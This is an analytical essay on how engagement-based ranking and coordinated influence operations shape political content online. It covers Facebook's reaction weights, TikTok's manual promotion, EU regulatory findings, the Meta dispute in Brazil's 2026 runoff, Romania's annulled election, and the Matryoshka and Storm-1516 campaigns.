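Audits and experiments on readers both treat the supply of posts as fixed. But people can see which of their posts did well, and may write more of that kind.

Members of Congress get far more engagement when they attack the other party than when they describe their achievements, according to an analysis of millions of posts reported by Petrova (2026) in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*. An earlier paper, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), found the same link between hostility and engagement but noted that it was only a correlation. However, *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) found that when American politicians mentioned someone from the other party, uncivil posts got less engagement than civil ones, by 8% for Democrats and 21% for Republicans. Anger raised engagement slightly.

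Engagement figures also reflect both what people like and what the ranking showed them, so one post may have more likes than another only because more people saw it. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (2025) notes that its own data have this problem, because Twitter amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democrats and did not publish view counts at the time.

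*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), by William Brady and his colleagues, is the best-known evidence that people learn from likes and shares to express more outrage. They used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual, that person was more likely to express outrage later. Following the same people over time rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that angry people are just more popular. It can't rule out others, such as a week-long scandal that increases both outrage and the likes it receives.

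Brady and his colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, in which they controlled the feedback. Feedback again affected how much outrage people chose to express, and so did the norms of their network. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes had less effect. This suggests that rewards matter most for people who do not yet habitually express outrage in public.

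Brady's study measured the effect of likes, not of ranking. For ranking to change what people post, it has to give outrage more likes than it would otherwise get, and people have to respond to the extra likes by posting more outrage. The audit by Milli and colleagues supports the first step and Brady's work supports the second, but they studied different users at different times, and neither tested both steps together.

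Short experiments on readers can miss this slower effect on supply, as Clementson argues. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and uses the idea to reconcile the conflicting results from Facebook and X. In his account, a ranked feed might persuade hardly anyone over three months and still do serious damage.

Most audits would miss the change in supply too. Suppose that angry posts make up 20% of the chronological feed and 30% of the ranked one, so the ranking amplifies them by 50%. Over several years, authors learn that angry posts reach more people, and the shares rise to 40% and 60%. An auditor repeating the comparison would again find 50% amplification and might conclude that nothing had changed, even though the share of angry posts had doubled in both feeds. To notice the rise, an auditor has to record the share in each feed, not just the ratio between them. Even then,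 the news might have caused the rise instead of the ranking.

A change in the ranking formula offers a better test. X has altered several of its weights since August 2026 and published the new values. Researchers could follow politicians who post on both X and Bluesky, and check whether only their X posts changed after a new weight took effect, since events in the news would affect both. If the ranking is responsible, the change should be largest for the kinds of post whose score changed most, and should come after a delay, because politicians need time to notice what works. Some may adjust at once after reading about a new weight in the press, which would also be an effect of the ranking on what they post.

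A platform could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning authors to two groups. For two months, it could give a little extra reach to angry posts in one group and calm posts in the other, then compare what the two groups write afterwards. The Reddit experiment with symbolic awards gives some reason for caution about expecting an effect, since unexpected praise did not make people post more. But those awards didn't favour one style over another, so the result is weak evidence about whether authors would change their tone.

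Researchers would also have to count who joins and who leaves. Suppose half of a network's authors are angry and half are calm, and nobody changes style. If half of the calm authors give up because nobody sees their posts, two thirds of those who remain are angry. A study of the same people over time, like Brady's, would find no learning, even though the supply of posts had shifted as Clementson predicts. If neither the authors nor their posts changed much in the year after a large change in the weights, there would be good reason to doubt his argument.

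## Company documents and regulators' findings

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking weights for everyone, and some political parties that relied on the platform later told the company how they had changed their posts in response. The public learned of this because an employee copied internal documents. Insiders and regulators can see weights, test results and fault reports that audit accounts can't record, but they usually publish only some of this material. A document may also prove that a company could steer its users, or wanted to, but contain no measurements of whether anyone's behaviour or beliefs changed.

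### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family, over videos and articles from publishers. He cited research suggesting that talking to people online is better for well-being than watching passively, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

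Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and US authorities. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the points system behind the change in the Journal's 2021 report. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. The system also adjusted these points according to how the poster and the person responding were connected.

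If a reply were worth 30 instead of 10, the political jibe in the earlier example would score 0.64 and the harbour photograph 0.16, so the jibe would score four times as high as the photograph instead of twice as high.

The documents also suggest a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, which worried Facebook's staff. Zuckerberg may have wanted both to improve people's well-being and to reverse that decline, since comments between friends would serve both goals.

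Facebook's researchers soon warned that European political parties felt the new ranking pushed them towards harsher posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This directly supports Clementson's argument that ranking alters what people post, but it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party criticised for negative campaigning has a reason to blame the algorithm. A comparison with the same party's posts on Twitter would have been more convincing.

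Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Part of the ranking boosted posts that were predicted to set off further comments and reshares down a chain of users. In spring 2020, Facebook removed this boost for posts about civic issues and health, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Staff proposed removing it more widely. By one employee's account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was unwilling to do so if it would substantially reduce "meaningful social interactions", the measure the company was trying to raise. Managers therefore knew of the trade-off and gave weight to engagement when they made the decision. This might count as manipulation under Baron's definition, which covers recklessness about the means.

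In 2021, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post on how Facebook had weighted emoji reactions. From 2017, Facebook counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut all reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, then in September of that year set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

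People clicked the angry face about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. Even at five points each, those clicks would have been worth only about 3% as much as the likes. The weight could still have made a large difference to the few posts that attracted most of the anger, but the totals are not evidence that anger dominated the average feed.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their overall activity did not fall. This suggests that Facebook could have made at least this change earlier without losing much activity. However, the published accounts contain no measurement of whether the change made anyone less angry or less hostile to political opponents.

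Facebook disputed the common account that it knowingly made its users angrier for profit. A spokesman said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, accused the Wall Street Journal of misrepresenting the motives of Facebook's leaders and employees. The company also pointed to the staff and systems it used to limit harmful posts. In August 2021, it said it was extending tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

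The argument about older divisions is correct but doesn't address the staff's narrower complaint that the formula favoured harmful posts. The 2020 election experiments support Facebook's position better, because removing all reshares did not measurably change political attitudes. So the staff could have been right about what reshares did to the feed even if the effect on opinions was small. But those experiments began more than two years after the 2018 change, too late to detect an effect that had already reached everyone.

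### Manual promotion at TikTok

Facebook's weights applied to everyone's posts. TikTok's staff could also choose individual videos to promote, as Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes in January 2023. She relied on internal documents and on six current and former employees of TikTok and ByteDance, its parent company. Staff called the practice "heating". They put a chosen video into people's For You feeds, the app's main stream of recommendations, until it reached a set number of views. TikTok did not label these videos, though it labels advertisements.

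According to the employees, TikTok used heating to attract influencers and brands by giving their videos a larger audience. Some staff also broke the rules by promoting their own accounts or those of people close to them. One such account received more than three million views.

TikTok said it promoted some videos to make the feed more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there, and that such videos made up about 0.002% of those in For You feeds. By contrast, according to one of the internal documents, heated videos received 1 to 2% of all daily views.

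Both figures could be right if TikTok's is a share of videos and the document's is a share of views. Heated videos would then be one in 50,000 videos but receive 1 to 2% of views, which is 500 to 1,000 times as many views per video as the average. If TikTok was counting how often heated videos appeared in feeds, the two figures conflict. They may also refer to different countries or periods.

Heating matters for steering because it lets staff promote a video regardless of what the recommender predicts. A company could use it to promote a candidate whose videos few people would have watched otherwise. The likes and watch time from those new viewers would be real, and the recommender might keep promoting the videos because of them. The reporting showed that staff had this power and sometimes misused it, but the uses it described were commercial or personal, and it gave no evidence that heating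 changed viewers' opinions. TikTok's US business has had new investors since January 2026, so its current practice there may be different.

### What EU law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets regulators demand internal records without waiting for a leak. Article 34 requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and any "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, and how outsiders might manipulate the service with fake accounts or automation.

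Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing the design of the service or testing and adapting the recommender. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The duties have applied to the first large platforms since August 2023, and the Commission was enforcing them in November 2026.

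A company can break the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) by failing to assess a foreseeable risk, even if nobody has measured any harm. This makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm, but it means that a finding that a company broke the DSA doesn't necessarily show that its platform steered users.

The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to a feed. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's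 November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act left this ban in place.

The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers how to generate recommendations, so a recommender can fall under the ban. A provider need not have meant to cause harm, but the technique itself has to be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A feed that drifted towards angry posts because they brought replies would be a difficult case. A prosecutor would also need evidence that people decided differently because of what they saw, and most studies of feeds lack it.

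### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The Commission has used the DSA to challenge both how TikTok keeps people watching and what it recommends to them. On 6 February 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, broke the law. It argued that features such as infinite scroll constantly reward people with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode", in which they keep watching without really deciding to. It also said that TikTok had overlooked signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it.

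Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok already offered screen-time limits, but the Commission considered such measures inadequate and suggested changes to the app's basic design. ByteDance had reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

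The second preliminary finding came on 6 November and concerned the "rabbit hole" effect of the For You feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission reasons that repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage people's mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. The finding covers both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. TikTok rejected the finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

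This is the feedback loop described at the start, applied to mood instead of politics. It is just as hard to tell whether the feed responded to unhappiness a teenager already felt or caused it, and the loop could do harm either way. The "rabbit hole" experiment by Liu and colleagues does little to answer this question, because it used short sessions of political videos and did not measure mental health.

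Both announcements are preliminary findings, so TikTok can reply and offer changes before the Commission rules. Cecilia Isola, a researcher at Italy's Fondazione SERICS, told Stokel-Walker that TikTok and the Commission would exchange information first, and that the appeals process after previous findings had taken a year or more. A separate investigation concerns TikTok's conduct around Romania's 2024 presidential election.

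If the Commission eventually forces TikTok to drop infinite scroll in Europe, researchers could compare changes in viewing time and sleep there with those in similar countries where the app stays the same. This could show more about the effect on users than these findings do. Tama Leaver, an internet researcher at Curtin University, expects platforms to offer quite different versions under different countries' rules.

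### Brazil's presidential runoff

On 10 October 2026, Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court and the data protection agency that Meta's platforms were favouring his runoff opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, three of the main channels the campaigns used. Bolsonaro had led in the first round, and the runoff was on 25 October, so voters had 15 days to judge the accusation.

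The campaign described problems going back to December 2025, including failures in its advertising accounts, interrupted view counts and limits on paying to promote posts. According to Reuters' *Meta employees said Lula’s accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (2026), Lula's party also said some of his posts had no share button and some of his stories had no sound or played too fast. A missing share button could reduce a post's reach both because viewers can't pass it on and because the ranking model has no shares to learn from.

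In its reply to the court on 12 October, Meta acknowledged that "technical issues" had curbed the reach of Lula's content, Ribeiro reported the next day in *Meta admits "technical issues" hurt Lula online. His campaign sees bias* (2026). Meta denied favouring anyone and said the faults were not limited to Brazil or to particular accounts. The campaign objected that Meta had given no evidence that other Brazilian candidates had suffered similar problems, according to Panamerican Dispatch's *Meta Acknowledges the Reduced Reach of Lula’s Profiles* (2026), a translation of an article critical of Meta.

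On 15 October, a judge of the electoral court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of political content about either candidate without justification, and not to let its chatbot, Meta AI, favour one of them. The next day, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported on leaked internal messages in which employees acknowledged that restrictions had hurt Lula's Instagram accounts and that the platform had recommended Bolsonaro's profile and WhatsApp channel. In the same messages, company engineers insisted that system failures and automated errors had caused the restrictions, according to *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026).

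Meta published a longer reply that day:

| Complaint | Meta's explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| View counts on Instagram videos froze | A fault in more than 100 countries, during which distribution stayed normal | Whether independent records confirm normal distribution |
| The campaign could not create some advertisements | A one-day fault in one tool | How much reach each campaign lost |
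| Meta AI refused to make images of Lula but made them of Bolsonaro | A loophole involving first names and candidates' numbers, which stayed open a day longer for Bolsonaro | Why the fix reached one candidate first |
| The platform recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels | None | The cause, and how many people saw the recommendations |

The last row is the most serious because the electoral court had ruled such recommendations illegal. A platform can prevent such recommendations, and X's published code contains a filter written for the same Brazilian elections. The frozen view counts matter less if Meta's explanation is right, because the fault would have hidden a video's popularity without reducing how many people saw it.

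*Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026) reports that Meta also said about 70% of its measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders. If so, a simple count of restrictions on each candidate would exaggerate any bias on Meta's part, though the other 30% would still need explaining.

A week later, the Brazilian outlet CTRL+Z published further leaks. Morales (2026) reported in *Leaked Meta Files Show Lula Glitches Persist* that internal files showed faults affecting only Lula's Instagram account, with six high-priority issues still open on 19 October. By 20 October, Meta had told the court that it was complying with the order on equal treatment, according to Panho (2026) in *O que a Meta disse ao TSE sobre suspeita de favorecimento*.

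If all six issues were of this kind and each was equally likely to hit either candidate, the chance of all six hitting Lula would be 1 in 64. That would be suspicious if the faults were unrelated, but one wrong setting on an account can cause many of them. A president's account may also differ from a senator's in ways that expose it to more errors. Files about Lula's account will contain Lula's problems, so investigators would need the equivalent files for Bolsonaro's.

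Supporters of the accusation also cited engagement figures. Lula's party calculated that Bolsonaro's page had 2.96 times the engagement of Lula's with 17.2% fewer followers, or about 3.6 times as much per follower. The watchdog group Sleeping Giants Brasil surveyed 300 Instagram videos from 30 accounts. It found that a typical video by Nikolas Ferreira, a right-wing congressman with 23 million followers, drew 38.25 million views, according to The Brazilian Report's *Why Meta matters in Brazilian elections* (2026). Only the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi drew more.

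Like the public counts on Musk's posts, these figures are weak evidence of favouritism because they don't separate popularity from promotion. Ferreira may simply make videos that many Brazilians want to watch. Meta could separate the two by releasing records of how often it showed each candidate's posts to people who didn't follow them, along with the engagement its model predicted for those posts. If posts with equal predicted engagement reached very different numbers of people, something other than ordinary ranking was responsible.

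The electoral court tried to obtain such information two days before the vote, when it gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they distributed political content, with a fine of 500,000 reais for each day of delay (Patriolino, 2026, *Entenda acusações de favorecimento a Flávio que a Meta deve explicar*). On 6 November, *Meta diz ao TSE que não favoreceu Flávio Bolsonaro em 2026* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that Meta had given the court data on reach to contest the campaign's case. Such data could be useful, but Meta has an interest in the result, so the court would need an independent check of how the company selected them.

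Lula won the runoff, but his victory doesn't show that the accusation was false or that the restrictions had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. In Civics of Technology's *Outsmarting the Algorithm, Taking to the Streets*, the education researcher Bruna Damiana Heinsfeld writes that some incidents affected Lula specifically while others were part of wider failures, and that the public lacks the evidence to resolve its suspicions. She also describes a test in which journalists asked Meta AI to draw imaginary animals as candidates. The chatbot added numbers to the pictures without being asked, including Bolsonaro's 22 but never Lula's 13. Training data full of one side's campaign images could produce that pattern, as could a filter that blocked only 13.

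There is good evidence that Meta's systems treated the two candidates unequally in some respects, because Meta admitted part of this and its employees reportedly acknowledged more. Nobody has shown that anyone at Meta intended it, and no published study has estimated how many votes it changed, if any. The dispute continued after the election, and by 14 November Meta faced 11 actions at the electoral court over the presidential race, on matters including suspected algorithmic interference and the spread of false content, according to Imirante's *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (2026).

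## Investigations of operations that used false engagement

Brazil's dispute was about how Meta's own systems treated two candidates, but outsiders can seek a similar advantage without the platform's help by buying comments, inflating view counts or paying popular accounts to repeat a story. Investigators have exposed many such operations, and they usually know far more about what the operators did than about how anyone responded. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", a rule she drew from years of analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

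### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him below 10%. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, just before the runoff.

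TikTok later reported a network of about the same size, with 27,217 accounts that worked through a fake-engagement provider, a business that sells likes, comments or followers. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), the accounts posted comments on a large scale to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR.

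VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, studied the election partly to prepare for similar campaigns in France. It concluded that someone had manipulated TikTok's algorithm in Georgescu's favour, using groups of accounts set up in advance and help from influencers. Its report, quoted in BTA's *French Report Looks into Manipulation of Social Media Algorithms*, describes how easily a topic's visibility on TikTok "can be imposed on users".

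By contrast, a February 2026 report by the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee concluded that the European Union, not Russia, had interfered in Romania's 2024 election. The report relied on internal TikTok documents, especially emails with Romanian electoral authorities and the European Commission, according to *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (Ernst, 2026). In one of them, TikTok told the Commission it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign.

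Each of these parties had a stake in the dispute. Romania's government had to justify cancelling an election, TikTok faced a possible fine, and the House majority was campaigning against European regulation of American platforms. Their accounts seem to conflict more than they do because the parties mix up four claims: that false engagement existed, that Russia ran it, that it changed TikTok's recommendations, and that it changed votes.

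There is good evidence that false engagement existed. TikTok reported the network while under investigation for failing to prevent this kind of manipulation, so it had little reason to invent it. The report doesn't contradict what TikTok told the Commission, because a fake-engagement provider works for whoever pays, and the provider's accounts could promote Georgescu without any link to his campaign. The similar size of the two networks doesn't show that they were the same one.

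Romania Insider places the network's activity in December 2024, after the first round in November. If the accounts posted in December, they can't explain Georgescu's first-round result. But December may be when TikTok found or removed them, in which case they may have been commenting for weeks beforehand.

The public evidence that Russia ran the network is weaker. In response to the House report, Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said Russian meddling was part of a broad campaign against European democracies and not limited to one platform. Romanian authorities also cited evidence provided by NATO, the EU and the United Kingdom of such interference. But a record of interfering elsewhere doesn't show who bought these comments. In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the payment for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party. The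 campaign helped Georgescu, although the party had its own candidate in the race. So a domestic party may have paid for a campaign that looked like a foreign operation, and it may not have intended the result.

The House majority also concluded more than its evidence supported. TikTok can see where accounts log in and which devices they share, but it usually can't see who paid an intermediary. TikTok's failure to find one particular network is weak evidence about other networks, other platforms or payments made outside the app.

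The fake comments could plausibly have affected TikTok's recommendations, since comments are engagement signals and the experiments on copied popularity showed that small false signals can attract real ones. But nobody outside TikTok can tell how far Georgescu's videos would have spread without them. An unexpected candidate with a talent for short videos may get a lot of real attention anyway. TikTok could check whether its recommender later treated videos that received many fake comments differently from similar videos that received few, but it has not published such a comparison.

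The effect on votes is the most uncertain. Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes, roughly 350,000 more than the candidate in third place. To put him in the runoff, false engagement would have had to win him about one in six of his votes, or half as many if it took them all directly from the third-placed candidate. The 350,000-vote margin was nearly 4% of all votes cast, while Facebook's voting message in 2012 raised turnout by about a quarter of a percentage point. The comparison is loose, because getting people to vote is different from changing whom they vote for. A little-known candidate also has more to gain from exposure than a famous one.

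The new election in May 2025 suggests that much of the demand for a candidate like Georgescu was real. The authorities had barred him from running, and TikTok had announced a team of 120 experts for the election. AUR's leader, George Simion, who campaigned as Georgescu's ally, still won about 41% in the first round before losing the runoff to Dan. But some people may have voted for Simion out of anger at the annulment, so his result can't show how Georgescu would have done without false engagement.

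The Constitutional Court annulled the election because it found that the campaign had broken rules on transparency, funding and equal opportunity, and it didn't have to show that votes had changed.

The European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act in December 2024. According to BTA, it covers coordinated or automated manipulation of the service, as well as TikTok's rules on political advertising and paid political content. In January 2026, the Commission said it was still collecting facts and data from everyone involved. Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained that the disinformation had already had its effects and that Europe needed to respond faster. On 8 October, the Commission was still asking TikTok for more evidence in the case, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor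 din România* (2026). The case is separate from the Commission's findings on TikTok's addictive design and "rabbit hole" effect. Because the Commission can demand internal records, it is better placed than anyone else outside TikTok to find out whether the fake comments changed recommendations.

### Matryoshka's view counts

Matryoshka is a pro-Russian operation that spreads fabricated stories through layers of fake accounts. Researchers from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks such accounts, named it after the Russian nesting doll. In September 2026, the operation began a campaign against Democrats in the US midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos with CNN's logo in which famous actors seem to accuse Democrats of terrible crimes and urge people not to vote for them. At least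 eight posts on X, each with two of the videos, appeared on 11 and 12 September.

The operators then used bots to inflate the view counts on such posts, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). By then, scores of clips also accused individual Democratic candidates of corruption and other misconduct.

Few real people seem to have seen the videos. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written digest of 18 outlets' coverage, cites Antibot4Navalny's report that Matryoshka's posts jumped to 200,000 views in their first hour and then levelled off. It also gives an estimate by the magazine Mother Jones that one post with an inflated count probably reached only a few thousand users. If 4,000 of a post's 200,000 views came from people, 98% of the count would be false.

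The timing supports a low estimate of how many of the viewers were people. When a post spreads through sharing, its views usually build up over hours or days as each new group of viewers passes it on. When a count jumps to 200,000 and then stops, it looks more like the views were bought. But only X could establish the exact number of people among the viewers.

X's published formula gives a post no fixed credit for the views it already has. The inflated counts would therefore have worked mainly by impressing people who saw them, but in the Reddit experiment with visible and hidden counts, the numbers had no significant effect on which posts people chose. The intended audience may not have been voters. A journalist might consider a clip with 200,000 views newsworthy, and whoever funded the campaign might take the number as proof of success. No public evidence shows which of these effects, if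 any, the operators wanted.

News coverage can also bring viewers to a fake video that few people had watched, so The Insider did not link to the posts.

### Eleven false stories about Zelensky

The Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads false stories mainly through paid influencers, whose followers are mostly real people. VIGINUM examined 77 of its stories and did not find widespread use of bot networks to promote them. Paying influencers to share a story is closer to hidden advertising than to buying likes. The first posts are paid for, but many of the reactions are sincere, so a platform that removed every bot would still count those reactions as engagement.

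Investigators know more about who is behind Storm-1516 than about who is behind the Romanian network. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) says the operation has been publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence agency. In November 2026, hackers published data from devices belonging to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia who is considered the operation's architect. The data confirm that a Russian think tank with government ties, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed Dougan's work, as Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation*.

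Researchers at Clemson University have also measured the effect of some of its stories. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) studied 11 false claims that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti. All 11 appeared between July 2023 and December 2024 and implied that the couple were spending Western aid on themselves.

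The stories contained distinctive words, which made them easy to trace. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenska together with the jeweller Cartier before the operation claimed she had spent a million dollars there, and it is hard to discuss the claim without naming Cartier. As Patrick Warren explains in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), the researchers could therefore use a commercial monitoring service to count how many posts mentioned Zelensky and how many of those also contained a story's words, instead of reading millions of posts.

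They did this for the four weeks before each story appeared, the week that began on the day of its release, and the four weeks after that. They then fitted the model

y(i, t) = a(i) + B(t) + error

where y(i, t) is story i's share of posts about Zelensky in week t, a(i) is its average share before release, and B(t) is the average increase across the 11 stories in week t. B(t) is zero before release. In effect, each story serves as its own comparison.

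The team used the same model for two other measures. One was the share of posts implying that Zelensky was corrupt, which a language model estimated from a random sample of 40,000 posts. The other was how often people searched Google for his name together with words from a story, relative to all searches for his name.

| | Posts with a story's words | Posts implying corruption | Searches with a story's words |
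|---|---|---|---|
| Average before release | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in week of release (percentage points) | +7.6† | +6.8† | +5.3† |
| One week later | +0.9† | −0.6 | +2.5† |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8† |
| Three weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

On average, almost 8% of the posts about Zelensky in the week a story was released contained that story's words. X had about 75,000 posts a day about him, so that share would be around 40,000 posts in a typical week. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 11 stories, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly 4 to 11 percentage points, is well above zero.

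The stories appear to have added to the accusations against Zelensky, not only changed their details. The share of posts implying corruption rose from about 10% to 17%, but it would have stayed near 10% if people who already called him corrupt had only switched to talking about yachts. Fact-checks did little to offset this. News outlets debunked nearly every story, often quickly, but posts supporting the idea that Zelensky was corrupt outnumbered posts disputing it by more than 27 to 1.

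The searches suggest that real people noticed the stories, since bots that post on X are unlikely to search Google. But some of those people were probably checking a story they doubted.

### What the Storm-1516 figures leave open

The study has no comparison group, so anything else that happened in the same week could affect the results. This is unlikely to matter much for the distinctive words, because few other events would make people mention Zelensky and a Bugatti together. It is a bigger problem for the corruption measure. If the operators released stories when the US Congress was debating aid to Ukraine, accusations of corruption might have risen anyway.

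The shares also depend on how much people were talking about Zelensky. Daily posts about him ranged from about 15,000 to 570,000, so a story released in a quiet week could take a large share of the conversation with relatively few posts.

The language model also made labelling errors. When the researchers compared its labels with human judgements of 299 posts, 87% of the posts it labelled as implying corruption were correct, but it found only 58% of the posts that people had labelled that way. If those rates applied to the whole sample, the average share of such posts would be about 15% rather than the measured 10%. These errors affect the estimated share more than its increase, unless the model was unusually good or bad at recognising Storm-1516's own stories.

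Warren and colleagues acknowledge that undetected bots might have inflated the figures for X. When they repeated the analysis without posts from the fifth of users with the fewest followers, the effects were similar or larger. That check works against simple bots but not against the influencers the operation paid, who had many followers. The operation therefore produced some of the measured conversation itself, though probably not much in a week with 40,000 posts.

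Each story faded quickly, so the operation had to keep producing new ones. The team estimates that the 11 stories raised the share of posts about corruption by about one percentage point over the 18 months, an increase of about 10% in that share. The team calculates that if Storm-1516's other stories were equally successful, the operation influenced 7 to 10% of the conversation about its chosen topics throughout the period. But the 11 stories made up only 17% of its known output, and others may have attracted much less attention.

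None of this measures whether people came to believe that Zelensky was corrupt. Earlier studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election, found no changes in attitudes or voting. Warren and colleagues argue that such studies can miss indirect effects. Someone who never saw the operation's posts may hear the yacht story from a friend, so comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't can understate the total effect. Experiments that switch individual users' feeds have the same problem.

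They also argue that propaganda can work without changing anyone's mind. Politicians respond to what their supporters seem to care about, so a false impression of public anger could influence policy. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. But she had opposed the aid long before the story appeared, and Congress approved a large aid package in April 2024. Support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. The campaign may have contributed to this, or people may have been following their party's leaders.

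Still, the study shows more than most investigations of influence operations, because it was clear which way Storm-1516 wanted to move the conversation, and the conversation moved that way just after each release. This is good evidence that an outside group can steer what people on X talk about for a week, but the effect on what they believe is still unknown.

### What AI changes

AI has made it easier to produce material for these operations. The celebrity videos in Matryoshka's campaign were AI fabrications, and Russia has used Chinese AI to spread falsehoods about the war in Ukraine, according to *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026). In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson researchers exposed the website DCWeekly as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. Morgan Wack of Clemson and his colleagues examined nearly 23,000 of its articles from before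 and after it began using AI tools. Its output doubled after the change, and its articles stayed as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

Several takedowns suggest that getting readers for a persuasive article is much harder than writing one. On 27 August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in ways that could manipulate the debate (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). The posts complained about electricity prices and the profits of companies that run data centres. X suggested that China had helped turn Americans against data centres.

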